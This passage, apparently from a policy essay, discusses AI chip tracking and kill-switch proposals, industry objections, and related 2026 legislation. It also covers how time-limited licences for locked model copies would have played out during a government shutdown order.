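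The chip industry opposes this milder measure too. Its trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips. If Foster's account is right, the industry's technical objections to tracking deserve some scepticism, but the separate objection to switches doesn't depend on whether they are feasible.

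On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills to tighten controls on chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Committee members wanted to add the bills to the annual defence bill. Nvidia's chief executive told the committee the same day that the company had deployed its own technology to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop it alone (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

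Aarne and Petrie suggest protections for schemes that do include a switch. An open design would let every country look for back doors. If rival countries still didn't trust it, each chip could contain two security processors, one from each side, and lock itself when their results differed. This would make it hard for either side to get round the rules secretly. But it would also give both sides a kill switch, because either could hide a flaw in its own processor that caused a mismatch on purpose.

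Another protection is a guaranteed minimum that no later decision can take away. Small computations would always be allowed, and running models that the authorities had already approved as safe might be too. Aarne and Petrie compare the minimum to a bill of rights, but expect it to be very hard to build into early versions. If it covered approved models, nobody could withdraw one that later turned out to be dangerous.

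Supporters can also argue that a locked copy gives a foreign customer more security than a hosted service. Fable 5 went offline on the day of the order and stayed off for more than two weeks. If customers had held encrypted copies on their own machines, with evenly staggered three-month licences that nobody could cancel early, only about a fifth of those licences would have expired during the 18 days of controls. But the government would have had to wait up to three months for the last copy to stop working, even if it had been right about the danger.
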